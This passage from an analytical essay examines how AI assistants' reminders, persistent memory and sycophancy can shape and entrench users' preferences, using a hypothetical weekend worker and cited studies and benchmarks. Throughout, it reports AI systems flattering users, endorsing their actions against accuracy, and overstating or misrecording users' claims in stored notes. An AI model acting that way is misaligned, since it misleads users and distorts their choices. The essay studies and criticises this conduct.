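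If the worker did say this in March, the reminder is accurate, but it can still pressure them to repeat their earlier answer, particularly if they have a strong preference for consistency. Their circumstances may also have changed since then.

If the worker only ever asked how to fit three reports into a Saturday, the reminder is wrong because the assistant has mistaken a request for a value. The worker may accept the description anyway because it sounds plausible. In the experiments on moral and political opinions, people were less likely to correct changes to their moderate answers than changes to their extreme ones. A mistaken reminder may therefore most influence people who have hardly made up their minds.

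A false record might change memories too. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping, answered questions about it and then discussed their answers, some of which the researchers had secretly altered. After people accepted an altered answer, 68% of their later answers moved towards the error.

A selective reminder is harder to catch because everything in it is true. The worker may have said in March that weekends were good for catching up, and in April that they missed having lunch with their sister. If the assistant mentions only the March remark, the worker has no error to correct. None of the experiments described here tested selective reminders, but Zaller and Feldman argue that people answer from whichever considerations come to mind. If that is right, reminding the worker of only one remark can affect their answer.

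No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether an assistant can change what users want by misdescribing values they stated earlier. In the closest study, *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and explain their choice. Each person made 20 choices, and for four of them the explanation page showed the rejected reply under a heading that said they had selected it. People failed to report 91% of these swaps. But they were judging unfamiliar text with little at stake, and would probably be better at spotting a false claim about their own lives.

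Users may not learn to be more careful, either. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received no feedback didn't adjust their reliance on an assistant to match how helpful it had been. A user who never checks old conversations gets little feedback about whether an assistant's reminders are right.

These results also limit what an assistant can learn when a user doesn't object. Suppose a reminder is equally likely to be right or wrong, and users never object to a correct one. If they don't object to half of the wrong ones, as in the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, their silence raises the probability that the reminder is right from 0.5 to 0.67. If they don't object to 91% of the wrong ones, as in Wu's experiment, the probability rises only to 0.52.

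### Reminders that people want

Reminders can also help people do what they have already decided to do. The economist Dean Karlan and colleagues reported in 2016 that reminder messages helped bank customers meet their savings goals. The customers had recently opened accounts designed to hold them to those goals, which suggests they wanted help keeping to them. Messages that mentioned both the goal and the financial reward for reaching it worked particularly well.

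The weekend worker might similarly decide to keep Sundays free and ask the assistant to speak up if they start planning work for one. In Bratman's terms, the reminder would help carry an earlier intention forward. If the assistant stayed silent to avoid influencing the worker, it would be ignoring a clear request and leaving them alone with the backlog. The worker could still decide that this Sunday is an exception, so the assistant would not be resisting a change of mind by reminding them.

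A good reminder would include the worker's own words, the date and the reason they gave at the time. "In March you wanted to work Saturdays until the audit. Is that still right?" is easier to check than "You value working weekends", and it gives the worker an obvious chance to say that the audit is over. If the worker has also said something that conflicts with the reminder, the assistant should mention that too.

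Even a careful reminder affects the answer that follows. If someone hears what they said in March and then agrees with it, their answer is less independent as evidence than if they had said the same thing unprompted. To find out whether the preference has lasted, the assistant should ask about this weekend before mentioning March.

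## Preferences that users and AI systems reinforce in each other

A reminder from an assistant can change a user's next answer, and the assistant may then adapt to the new answer. If this repeats, the two can push each other in the same direction. For example, a weekend worker mentions a slight liking for Saturday work, the assistant replies a little more enthusiastically than the worker wrote, and the worker warms to the idea. The worker's next request sounds keener, which gives the assistant more evidence that the worker likes Saturday work.

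### Ten slightly exaggerated replies

We can put the worker's leaning on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers free weekends) to 1 (strongly prefers working). Suppose the assistant's reply expresses that leaning multiplied by a, and the worker then moves a fraction k of the way towards the reply. After each round,

new leaning = old leaning × (1 + k(a − 1)).

If a is 1.2 and k is a quarter, the leaning grows by 5% a round. A leaning of 0.2 becomes 0.21 after one round and about 0.33 after ten. None of the replies would look like pressure, since the first one expresses a leaning of only 0.24. If the assistant matches the worker's leaning (a = 1), it stays at 0.2 however readily the worker follows. If the assistant expresses it at 0.8 of its strength, it falls to about 0.12 after ten rounds.

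When a user and an AI system amplify a preference in each other, the record shows the same preference ten times, growing firmer. We would expect much the same record from someone who had thought about their weekends and kept finding new reasons to spend them working.

This model leaves out other influences on the worker, such as tiredness and family lunches. Suppose these also pull the worker's leaning a tenth of the way back towards 0.2 in each round. The leaning then reaches only 0.28 after ten rounds and eventually levels off at 0.4. It would reach the end of the scale only if the pull back were weaker than about 6% a round.

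### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on parts of this loop, with 1,401 people in total. In the first, 50 people saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers then classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

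Another 50 people judged 300 sets with the network. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, 61.4% of their first answers were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it.

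Glickman and Sharot also ran a version with people in place of the network. These people studied the original group's answers and then judged new sets, answering "more sad" about 55% of the time. Fifty other participants paired with them showed no clear increase in bias (51.5%, compared with 50.6% beforehand). These fifty changed their answers after 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people paired with the network.

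People's beliefs about their partner also affected their answers. When the researchers told 50 people that the network was a person, "more sad" answers rose to 55.3% by the last block. When they told another 50 that their human partners were an AI, the figure rose to 54.6%. Both increases were smaller than the increase among people who knew they were working with the network.

People can also amplify each other's biases, at least when they have a motive. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues found in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* that passing judgments through a network of people amplified motivational biases in a simple decision task. The weekend worker's colleagues may well have a stake in Saturday work, unlike Glickman and Sharot's human partners, who had nothing to gain from judging a face as sad or not.

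The neural network amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3% bias, it showed the same 3% bias. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because always giving the more common answer is the best way to predict random answers. An assistant could therefore amplify a leaning without flattering anyone. If the worker asks for a full Saturday 53 times and a light one 47 times, with no pattern the assistant can detect, a system built to guess right as often as possible will always suggest the full Saturday.

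In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised the average bias in their own estimates from 0.6 points to 2.7. Working with an accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate. The two algorithms had equal influence by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. The third experiment, with 100 people, used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. White men made up 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

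These results are good evidence that people can absorb a machine's bias, but they don't show a complete loop. One group of people taught the network its bias and a different group learned it from the network, and the researchers didn't train a new network on the shifted answers. They also didn't test how long the effect lasts. Most of the judgments had correct answers, unlike a preference about Saturdays.

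### Can a whole population get stuck?

A system that learns from many users could spread a shared leaning among them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this could lead to "lock-in", in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

Their mathematical model has a group of users and one AI, all estimating the same unknown quantity. The users gather evidence of their own and combine it with the AI's belief, which is partly based on theirs. But they treat the AI as an independent source, so they count some of their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's belief, λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, and N − 1 the number of users. The group converges on a false answer if

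(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With one user, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so either the user or the assistant must trust the other's belief more than its own. An assistant designed to defer to its user might do that. The worker might then take "Saturdays seem to suit you" as a second opinion, when it mostly repeats their own.

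Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, each run by a small OpenAI language model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on topics such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model, acting as an expert authority, read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the agents updated their views. On all four topics, the agents' views converged near one end of the scale. Because the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from the world, the simulations show how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is among people.

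The researchers looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT's models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were. Their main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

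Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results were more consistent around the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches, though other measures gave mixed results for one switch. The researchers also looked at the most active 1% of users, adjusting for differences between individuals and for changes over time. All six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

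This analysis assumes that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it. But an update can change what people use a model for without changing what they believe. If a new version is better at drafting legal arguments, for example, users may ask it fewer moral questions of other kinds. The analysis also assumes that these conversations resemble ChatGPT conversations in general, since OpenAI may never have trained its models on these ones. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They suggest a randomised experiment, perhaps using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users.

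Even a proven loss of diversity would not show that individual preferences had become entrenched. If a hundred people with different views come to agree, many of them must have changed their minds. Their preferences would look unstable while they were converging and very stable after lock-in.

### Replies that take the user's side

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, is a more direct way to amplify a leaning. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026), the best-known study of its effects on users, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did on average. On one dataset, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers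 had chosen only posts where the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human figure was zero.

The size of the gap depends on the human baseline used for comparison. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers' reply to a letter about the study, accepts that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, among other roles. The models tested are also no longer current, since Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint says the tests ran between March and August 2025.

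Sycophancy can be hard to spot because the models studied rarely told users outright that they were right (Stanford University, 2026). When one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model described this as "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who got the approving version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, and they rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher. The effects on people's conviction that they were in the right were larger in two experiments with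 imagined conflicts, which involved 1,605 people.

But this comparison can't show whether approval raised people's conviction or disapproval lowered it. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal topics every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest had no chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. Their certainty also didn't grow over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable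 chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did.

The evidence is mixed. In another of the project's studies, 391 people rated an agreeable chatbot better than a neutral one at giving them confidence and clarity about what to do. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a single sycophantic conversation left people with more extreme political views. Still, the disapproving chatbot probably caused part of the one-point difference in conviction that Cheng and colleagues found.

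The effect on people's wish to return held up better. After three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family, a smaller gap than among people with the neutral version. When 500 others tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Stored memories may make an assistant more agreeable, but they did not affect the three-week results because those chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

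Sycophancy could therefore make an attitude recur more often without making anyone more convinced of it. As an invented example, suppose a worker has a 90% chance of returning each week to an agreeable assistant and an 80% chance of returning to a neutral one. The chance of ten returns in a row is about 35% with the agreeable assistant and 11% with the neutral one, even if the worker feels the same about Saturdays in both cases. However, people may not act on their stated intentions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective AI as less respectful than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 compared with 4.47 out of 5) but talked to both for about the same number of turns.

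Telling users about the problem may not solve it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust and their interest in returning, but had no reliable effect on how right they thought they were in the conflict. Everyone in this experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so it did not repeat the comparison with other kinds of reply.

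### Letting the final preferences decide

If assistants inevitably influence what people want, someone has to decide which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several conditions for this, one of which they call reflective endorsement. It judges the whole course of an interaction by the preferences the person has at the end. The person's dissatisfaction, looking back, must stay below some limit:

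D(τ; θ_T) < ε.

Here τ is everything that happened, including how the person's preferences changed; θ_T is their preferences at the final time T; and ε is the limit. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would now prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.

Judging an assistant by users' later preferences is appealing because people often come to regret what they wanted, or to be glad of something they resisted. A worker who was annoyed in March when an assistant questioned their Saturday plans might be grateful by June. If we judged the assistant by the worker's preferences in March, we would count helpful advice as a failure.

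Users may judge an assistant by preferences it helped to produce. If one assistant gradually persuaded the worker to love working weekends, and another persuaded the same worker to love free ones, each could leave the worker approving of everything that happened, so both assistants would pass the test. Beth, whose dean had brainwashers make her as devoted to philosophy as a colleague, would pass it too.

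The test could even favour manipulation if used alone. Suppose the limit on dissatisfaction is 0.1. An honest assistant that presents both sides might leave the worker with some doubts and a dissatisfaction of 0.15, and so fail, while a manipulative one that removes every doubt would pass with 0.02.

The choice of final date also matters, because a worker may approve in June and regret the lost weekends by December. Kanwal and Tran recognise this and suggest that a test could instead require approval over a period.

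### Limits on how far an assistant may push

Kanwal and Tran require more than final approval. Their most direct safeguard, bounded influence, compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the assistant. It limits both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

In the model with ten rounds, the baseline could be an assistant that doesn't amplify, which leaves the worker at 0.2. The amplifying assistant opens a gap of 0.01 after one round and about 0.13 after ten, and the gaps over all ten rounds total about 0.64. A limit of 0.3 on that total would stop the assistant in the seventh round, whether or not the worker approved. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each gap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula restricts how far preferences have moved from the baseline.

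This safeguard answers the objection only if the baseline is good. If the baseline is an ordinary commercial assistant that already amplifies by 1.2, the measured influence is zero. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also accept that minimal intervention isn't always right, because preserving someone's agency may require more intervention if their existing preferences involve addiction or violence.

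Another safeguard, inner coherence, limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. It would count against Saturday work if the worker does it to support their family but it damages family life. However, an assistant could remove that conflict by making the worker care less about their family. The safeguard of epistemic integrity requires that an assistant not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference, so it would rule out falsely telling the worker that all their colleagues work Saturdays. It wouldn't rule out praising the worker's dedication, since it doesn't cover disagreements about values.

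Finally, when an assistant is unsure what someone wants, Kanwal and Tran think it should protect the person's ability to choose differently later. For the weekend worker, that might mean suggesting a plan for one Saturday instead of a standing arrangement that makes friends stop inviting them to lunch.

Together, these conditions are much harder to satisfy through manipulation than a requirement of final approval would be. But Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits, the baseline or how to measure preferences, and they acknowledge that each choice involves a value judgment. An assistant would also have to infer the person's preferences from conversations it had already influenced.

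Final regret is therefore more informative than final approval. If the worker regrets the arrangement despite months of encouragement, the encouragement can't explain the regret. Approval would be better evidence if the worker gave it after several weeks without the assistant, knowing that the assistant had suggested the first Saturday plan and agreed with every later one.

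## ChatGPT's memory and what consistency shows once preferences are stored

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now offer persistent memory, which the chatbots in the three-week study lacked. It stores or infers information about a user and supplies it to later sessions. If the weekend worker mentions Saturdays once, the assistant can bring that preference into the next nine conversations by itself.

### From notes on request to notes in the background

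OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of short notes called saved memories. As OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip in July. The notes tended to go out of date. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, they also were not linked to the conversations they came from, so a user who deleted a chat had to delete the memory separately.

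In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads a user's past chats and selects what to carry forward. It can pick up details that users mention without asking ChatGPT to remember them. The first version wasn't good enough to replace the list of saved memories, so ChatGPT used both.

The version of ChatGPT's memory that OpenAI launched in June 2026 combines many conversations into one regularly updated picture of the user. It also revises entries as time passes, so after a trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

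These changes have shifted much of the work of writing memories from the user to the system. In 2024, the weekend worker would probably have had to say, "Remember that I work Saturdays." Now the system may write a similar note after reading several requests for Saturday plans, although the worker never called it a preference.

### What users can see and correct

By late October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers. The summary leaves some things out, and any sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the original source.

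Anthropic redesigned Claude's memory in August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a list of topics that Claude updates during conversations and that users can read, edit or delete. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. It therefore normally wouldn't store an opinion on abortion, like those in the Florida survey, but it could store a habit of working on Saturdays.

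Google began rolling out a similar summary for Gemini in November. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) says it used to be difficult to keep track of what Gemini remembered. The summary is officially for adults in the United States with a Google AI plan, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked on a free account elsewhere. If users connect other Google services, Gemini can personalise its replies using their email, photos, searches and YouTube history. Gemini's information about someone's weekends could therefore come from their searches rather than from anything they told it.

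### Three tests of good memory

OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful information forward, follows the user's preferences and constraints, and stays current. To test preferences, for instance, it checks whether a user who once said they were vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions when they ask about preparing meals. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's own evaluations, factual recall rose from 67.9% in the 2025 system to 82.8% in the 2026 system, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

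A higher adherence score means ChatGPT acts on stored preferences more reliably, whether or not the user still has them. Someone who goes back to eating meat without telling ChatGPT could keep getting lentil recipes because ChatGPT would still be following the stored preference.

The requirement to stay current should catch some of these cases. But OpenAI's examples are a trip and a birthday party, which end on known dates. A liking for Saturday work has no end date, so the system may not detect when the worker tires of it.

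### How memory changes the evidence

Memory gives users less reason to restate their preferences. That is much of its appeal, and it may even benefit the worker by sparing them repetition that can strengthen an opinion. But an observer learns less from "plan my Saturday" than from "I still want to work this Saturday." The worker may not have mentioned the preference because it hasn't changed, or because the assistant never gave them a reason to think about it.

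The stored preference also shapes the reply. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore without mentioning any interests. The version without memory suggests hawker centres, Little India and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. The version with memory plans a day of wildlife, advises against Sentosa, and ranks hawker centres last because of the user's seating preferences. The second plan probably suits that user better. But if they follow it, their chat history will contain another trip that fits the profile, even though they never turned down the beach themselves.

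A system may also record its own inference as though the user had said it. "Help me fit three reports into Saturday" can become the much broader "prefers to work at weekends". Such inferences are often wrong. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, and two models then inferred each student's political views from the conversations. 71% of the students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's.

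Finally, an entry can outlast the view it records. The worker might want Saturdays only until an audit, and the entry might stay after it ends. Deleting the old conversation may not remove the entry. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memories from a deleted chat remain until the user deletes them too, and ChatGPT's saved memories work the same way.

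Some newer features let the assistant raise the subject first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe "dots", always-on agents that began rolling out in September and can text users without waiting for a message. If a dot texts the worker on Friday to ask which reports to schedule for Saturday, the preference has recurred, but the worker didn't bring it up.

### Ten sessions, 2.8 independent statements

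Suppose the worker asks for a Saturday plan in the first session and the assistant stores the preference. In each of the next nine sessions, the worker says something that matches it. But each of these later statements has an 80% chance of merely echoing the stored one, perhaps because the assistant opened with a Saturday plan and the worker typed "same again". The average number of independent statements in the ten sessions is then

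1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8.

If each statement after the first has an 80% chance of being an echo, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine later statements are echoes and only the first is independent. Collecting ten independent statements would take 46 sessions on average. The 80% is hypothetical, and none of the studies described here measured the real figure. If it were 50%, ten sessions would contain 5.5 independent statements on average.

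The evidence is weaker still because an observer usually can't tell which statements are echoes. Suppose a worker with a settled preference for Saturdays would express a preference for them in 90% of independent statements, and a worker without one would do so in 60%. Each independent statement preferring Saturdays then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a settled preference. Ten of them would have a combined ratio of about 58 and raise the probability of a settled preference from 0.5 to 0.98.

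With memory switched on, the chance that a later statement matches is

- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if the preference is settled
- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if it isn't.

The likelihood ratio for each later match is now only about 1.07. All ten sessions together have a ratio of about 2.6, which raises the probability that the worker has a settled preference from 0.5 to 0.73. Habit could have produced that preference just as well as reflection.

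A later statement that conflicts with the stored preference is as strong evidence against a settled preference as it would be without memory. In this example, such a statement has a probability of 0.02 if the preference is settled and 0.08 if it isn't, so it is four times as likely when the preference isn't settled. It would take about 22 more matching sessions to offset a single remark like "I'd rather have this Saturday off". An assistant that treats such a remark as a blip in a long, consistent record gives it far too little weight.

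One matching statement from a session without memory would also count for about as much as six with memory on. ChatGPT users can start an unpersonalised temporary chat, and Gemini users can switch personalisation off for a single chat where that option is available. The worker will still remember earlier conversations, so this isn't a completely fresh start, but the assistant won't supply the answer.

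### How stored claims change a model's answers

An assistant could echo stored preferences less often by checking whether they still hold or apply. But several benchmarks suggest that models tend to rely on memory even when it is wrong or irrelevant.

Jain and colleagues tested models' personal advice by adapting Cheng and colleagues' Reddit test. They compared replies written with no background, with two weeks of a student's conversations, and with a short memory profile of the student. The profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4's 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini's 16%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the students' conversations, but also 15% more agreeable with synthetic ones. So some of the increase may come from having any earlier conversation, rather than from information about the person.

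*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. It tested 18 models on 500 pairs, each made up of a set of memories and a question. In 200 pairs, the answer should not have depended on the user's beliefs, and the median model failed 97% of the time. In another 200, the memory that could mislead the model came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the median failure rate was 53%. The last 100 could only be answered well by using memory, so a model couldn't do well overall by ignoring it. The researchers used a search procedure to find memories and questions that made models fail, so the results show that memory can mislead a model badly, but not how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

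Memory can also make an assistant's replies more alike. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions about 20 users. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. About half the questions tested for repetition, meaning nearly the same answer to different questions about one interest. GPT-4o-mini scored 72 out of 100 for variety without memory and between 54 and 63 with it. Some of the consistency in a long record of conversations may therefore come from the assistant.

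Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant. The models' attention, a measure of how heavily they draw on each part of their input, was then more than twice as high for the memories as for the user's question, after adjusting for length. Memory also lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on rejecting false claims about what the user had told it before, from 68 to between 22 and 27. If the worker wrongly recalls deciding to give up Sundays too, an assistant may well agree.

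### What a short note leaves out

Part of the problem arises when a system reduces a conversation to a note. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, then asked five models a related question. They gave the models either the whole conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems had kept, and counted how often a model that had answered correctly with no background switched to the user's mistaken answer.

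On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from a system called Mem0. With two other systems, MemOS and Zep, it switched 34.3% and 18.1% of the time. The differences were much smaller on scientific and medical questions, where the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that the systems keep snippets of what the user said and drop the assistant's corrections. With Mem0, it made almost no difference to later answers whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's moral mistake or argued against it (43.7% and 42.1%). When the user also admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. The same systems could help when the user had been right. With accurate notes, the models corrected between 72% and 87% of their initial mistakes on moral questions.

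These were mistaken beliefs rather than preferences, but a similar loss would matter a great deal for endorsement. The worker might spend twenty minutes weighing the reports against lunches with their sister, then decide to try working Saturdays until the audit. A note that reads "prefers to work on Saturdays", which would be the same if the worker had never thought about it, records the preference but omits the deliberation that was the best evidence of endorsement.

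### Claims that agents write down themselves

PersistBench supplied the memories in advance, whereas Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let AI agents choose what to save. Their benchmark has 1,600 tasks, made from 100 claims that a user presents in four ways (such as a passing opinion or a rule for future work) and at four paces. In each task, the agent has a five-turn conversation containing the claim. The researchers then erase the conversation but keep any notes the agent saved, and ask three neutral questions in a new session.

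In one task, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and asks for a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent notes that the user prefers this method. Later, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

Across sixteen models and two agent frameworks, agents relied on the claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% of runs where they hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the agent overstated the claim when saving it, giving it more authority than the user had, for instance by recording an opinion as a stable preference.

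The gap between 68.1% and 35.6% probably exaggerates the effect of saving, because the agents chose which claims to save and may have chosen ones they were already inclined to accept. The tests of remedies are more informative because the researchers intervened. With one model, MiniMax-M3, a strong instruction against saving reduced failures to the level of runs with no saved note. Editing the note afterwards reduced failures from 36.3% to 30.3% in one framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other, and worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. A worker who finds a mistaken entry would therefore probably do better to edit it as well as complain about it in the chat.

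Newer models fail less often. GPT-5.5 failed in 71% of runs in one framework and 53% in the other, while GPT-6 Sol failed in 15% and 13%. Even among the newer models, a saved note more than doubled the failure rate.

### Effects on models and effects on people

All five studies measured what models wrote. None tested whether memory changed what users wanted or how sure they were of it. Jain and colleagues used real people's conversations but asked those people only to rate the models' inferences and explanations.

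We can't assume that users are swayed by the models, since even three weeks with an agreeable chatbot didn't clearly make people more certain than a neutral one did. Users may also ignore a mistaken memory, or be annoyed enough to correct it. But reminding people of an earlier answer can influence their next one, and memory gives an assistant many more chances to remind them.

A randomised trial could help settle whether memory entrenches users' preferences. Researchers could switch memory off for a random half of a large group of new users, wait three months, and then have a person ask everyone about preferences they had mentioned in the first week. If the users with memory had changed their preferences less but gave no better reasons for them, memory would probably be a cause of entrenchment. Without such a trial, the benchmarks show only that a record of consistency may come partly from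 the system, not that the system has made anyone's preferences harder to change.

### Records that can show a change of mind

Memory can also improve the evidence. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh has no record that the worker wanted Saturdays only until the audit, or that they have changed their mind twice since March. A good record could show both, if the system keeps old entries instead of overwriting them.

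*Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which each entry links to the messages it came from and is labelled as the user's own belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. Each entry also has two dates, one for when the fact holds and one for when the system learned it. If the user changes their mind, the system marks the old entry as no longer true but keeps its text. Restating a fact confirms the existing entry instead of creating a new one.

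The weekend worker's record might look like this:

| Entry | Whose claim | Learned | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to work Saturdays until the audit | Worker | 6 March | 6 March to 12 June |
| Saturdays seem to suit the worker | Assistant | 13 March | From 13 March |
| The audit is over | Objective fact | 12 June | From 5 June |
| Wants Saturdays free unless a deadline is close | Worker | 12 June | From 12 June |

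The full record shows that the worker's preference had a reason and an end date, and that the worker reconsidered it when the reason went away. That is close to what Bratman means by a policy. A summary that read "usually works Saturdays" would fit most of these months but leave out these important details. The record also keeps the assistant's opinion about Saturdays separate from the worker's, and the links let readers check whether the assistant had mentioned Saturdays first.

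The company that makes the memory system Reglos tested it on 5,000 questions about people's preferences, many of which had changed or were only implied. Reglos answered 67.7% correctly, while the best of three other memory systems answered 53.8% correctly with the same language model. Reglos's lead was clearest on sensitive information and on things the user had asked it to forget, where it scored 78.1% and the others scored between 11.8% and 61.3%. Better records would solve only part of the problem, because in 31% of the failures that the researchers traced during development, the model already had the evidence it needed and misused it. Records also can't help when a user changes their mind without telling the assistant.

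Keeping everything also has a drawback. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that people rely on each other's forgetting to forgive, start again and become someone different. A person who used to boast about working every weekend can normally stop without anyone bringing it up. An AI company that keeps the whole history can choose which parts of it to mention, while the user has no comparable record to answer with. The argument is conceptual and presented without data, but it is a good reason to let users see the same record as the system and delete entries from it.

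Deleting entries makes the record less reliable as evidence. If the worker removes the entries that embarrass them, the remaining ones will make the worker look more consistent than they were. The worker's wish to delete should still come first, since the memory is for their benefit. The assistant should then be less confident about what the remaining entries mean.

Reading the record can also lead someone to think about a preference for the first time. A worker may be surprised to find "prefers to work at weekends" on the memory page. Changing the entry would be good evidence that they reject the description. Leaving it alone is weaker evidence that they accept it, because people often let mistaken descriptions of themselves stand. A worker who confirms the entry has only agreed that it is accurate. To find out whether they endorse the preference, the assistant would have to ask whether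 they are glad to have it.

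## Assistants that hold users to an earlier position

A user may also contradict the record outright. Suppose after nine months of Saturday plans, the weekend worker writes one Friday, "Draft a message telling my manager I won't work weekends any more." The assistant could write it, ask what has changed, or write something milder, such as a request for a short break from weekend work. The right choice depends partly on whether the old pattern or the new request is closer to what the worker endorses, and the assistant usually has to act without knowing which.

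### Changes that models miss

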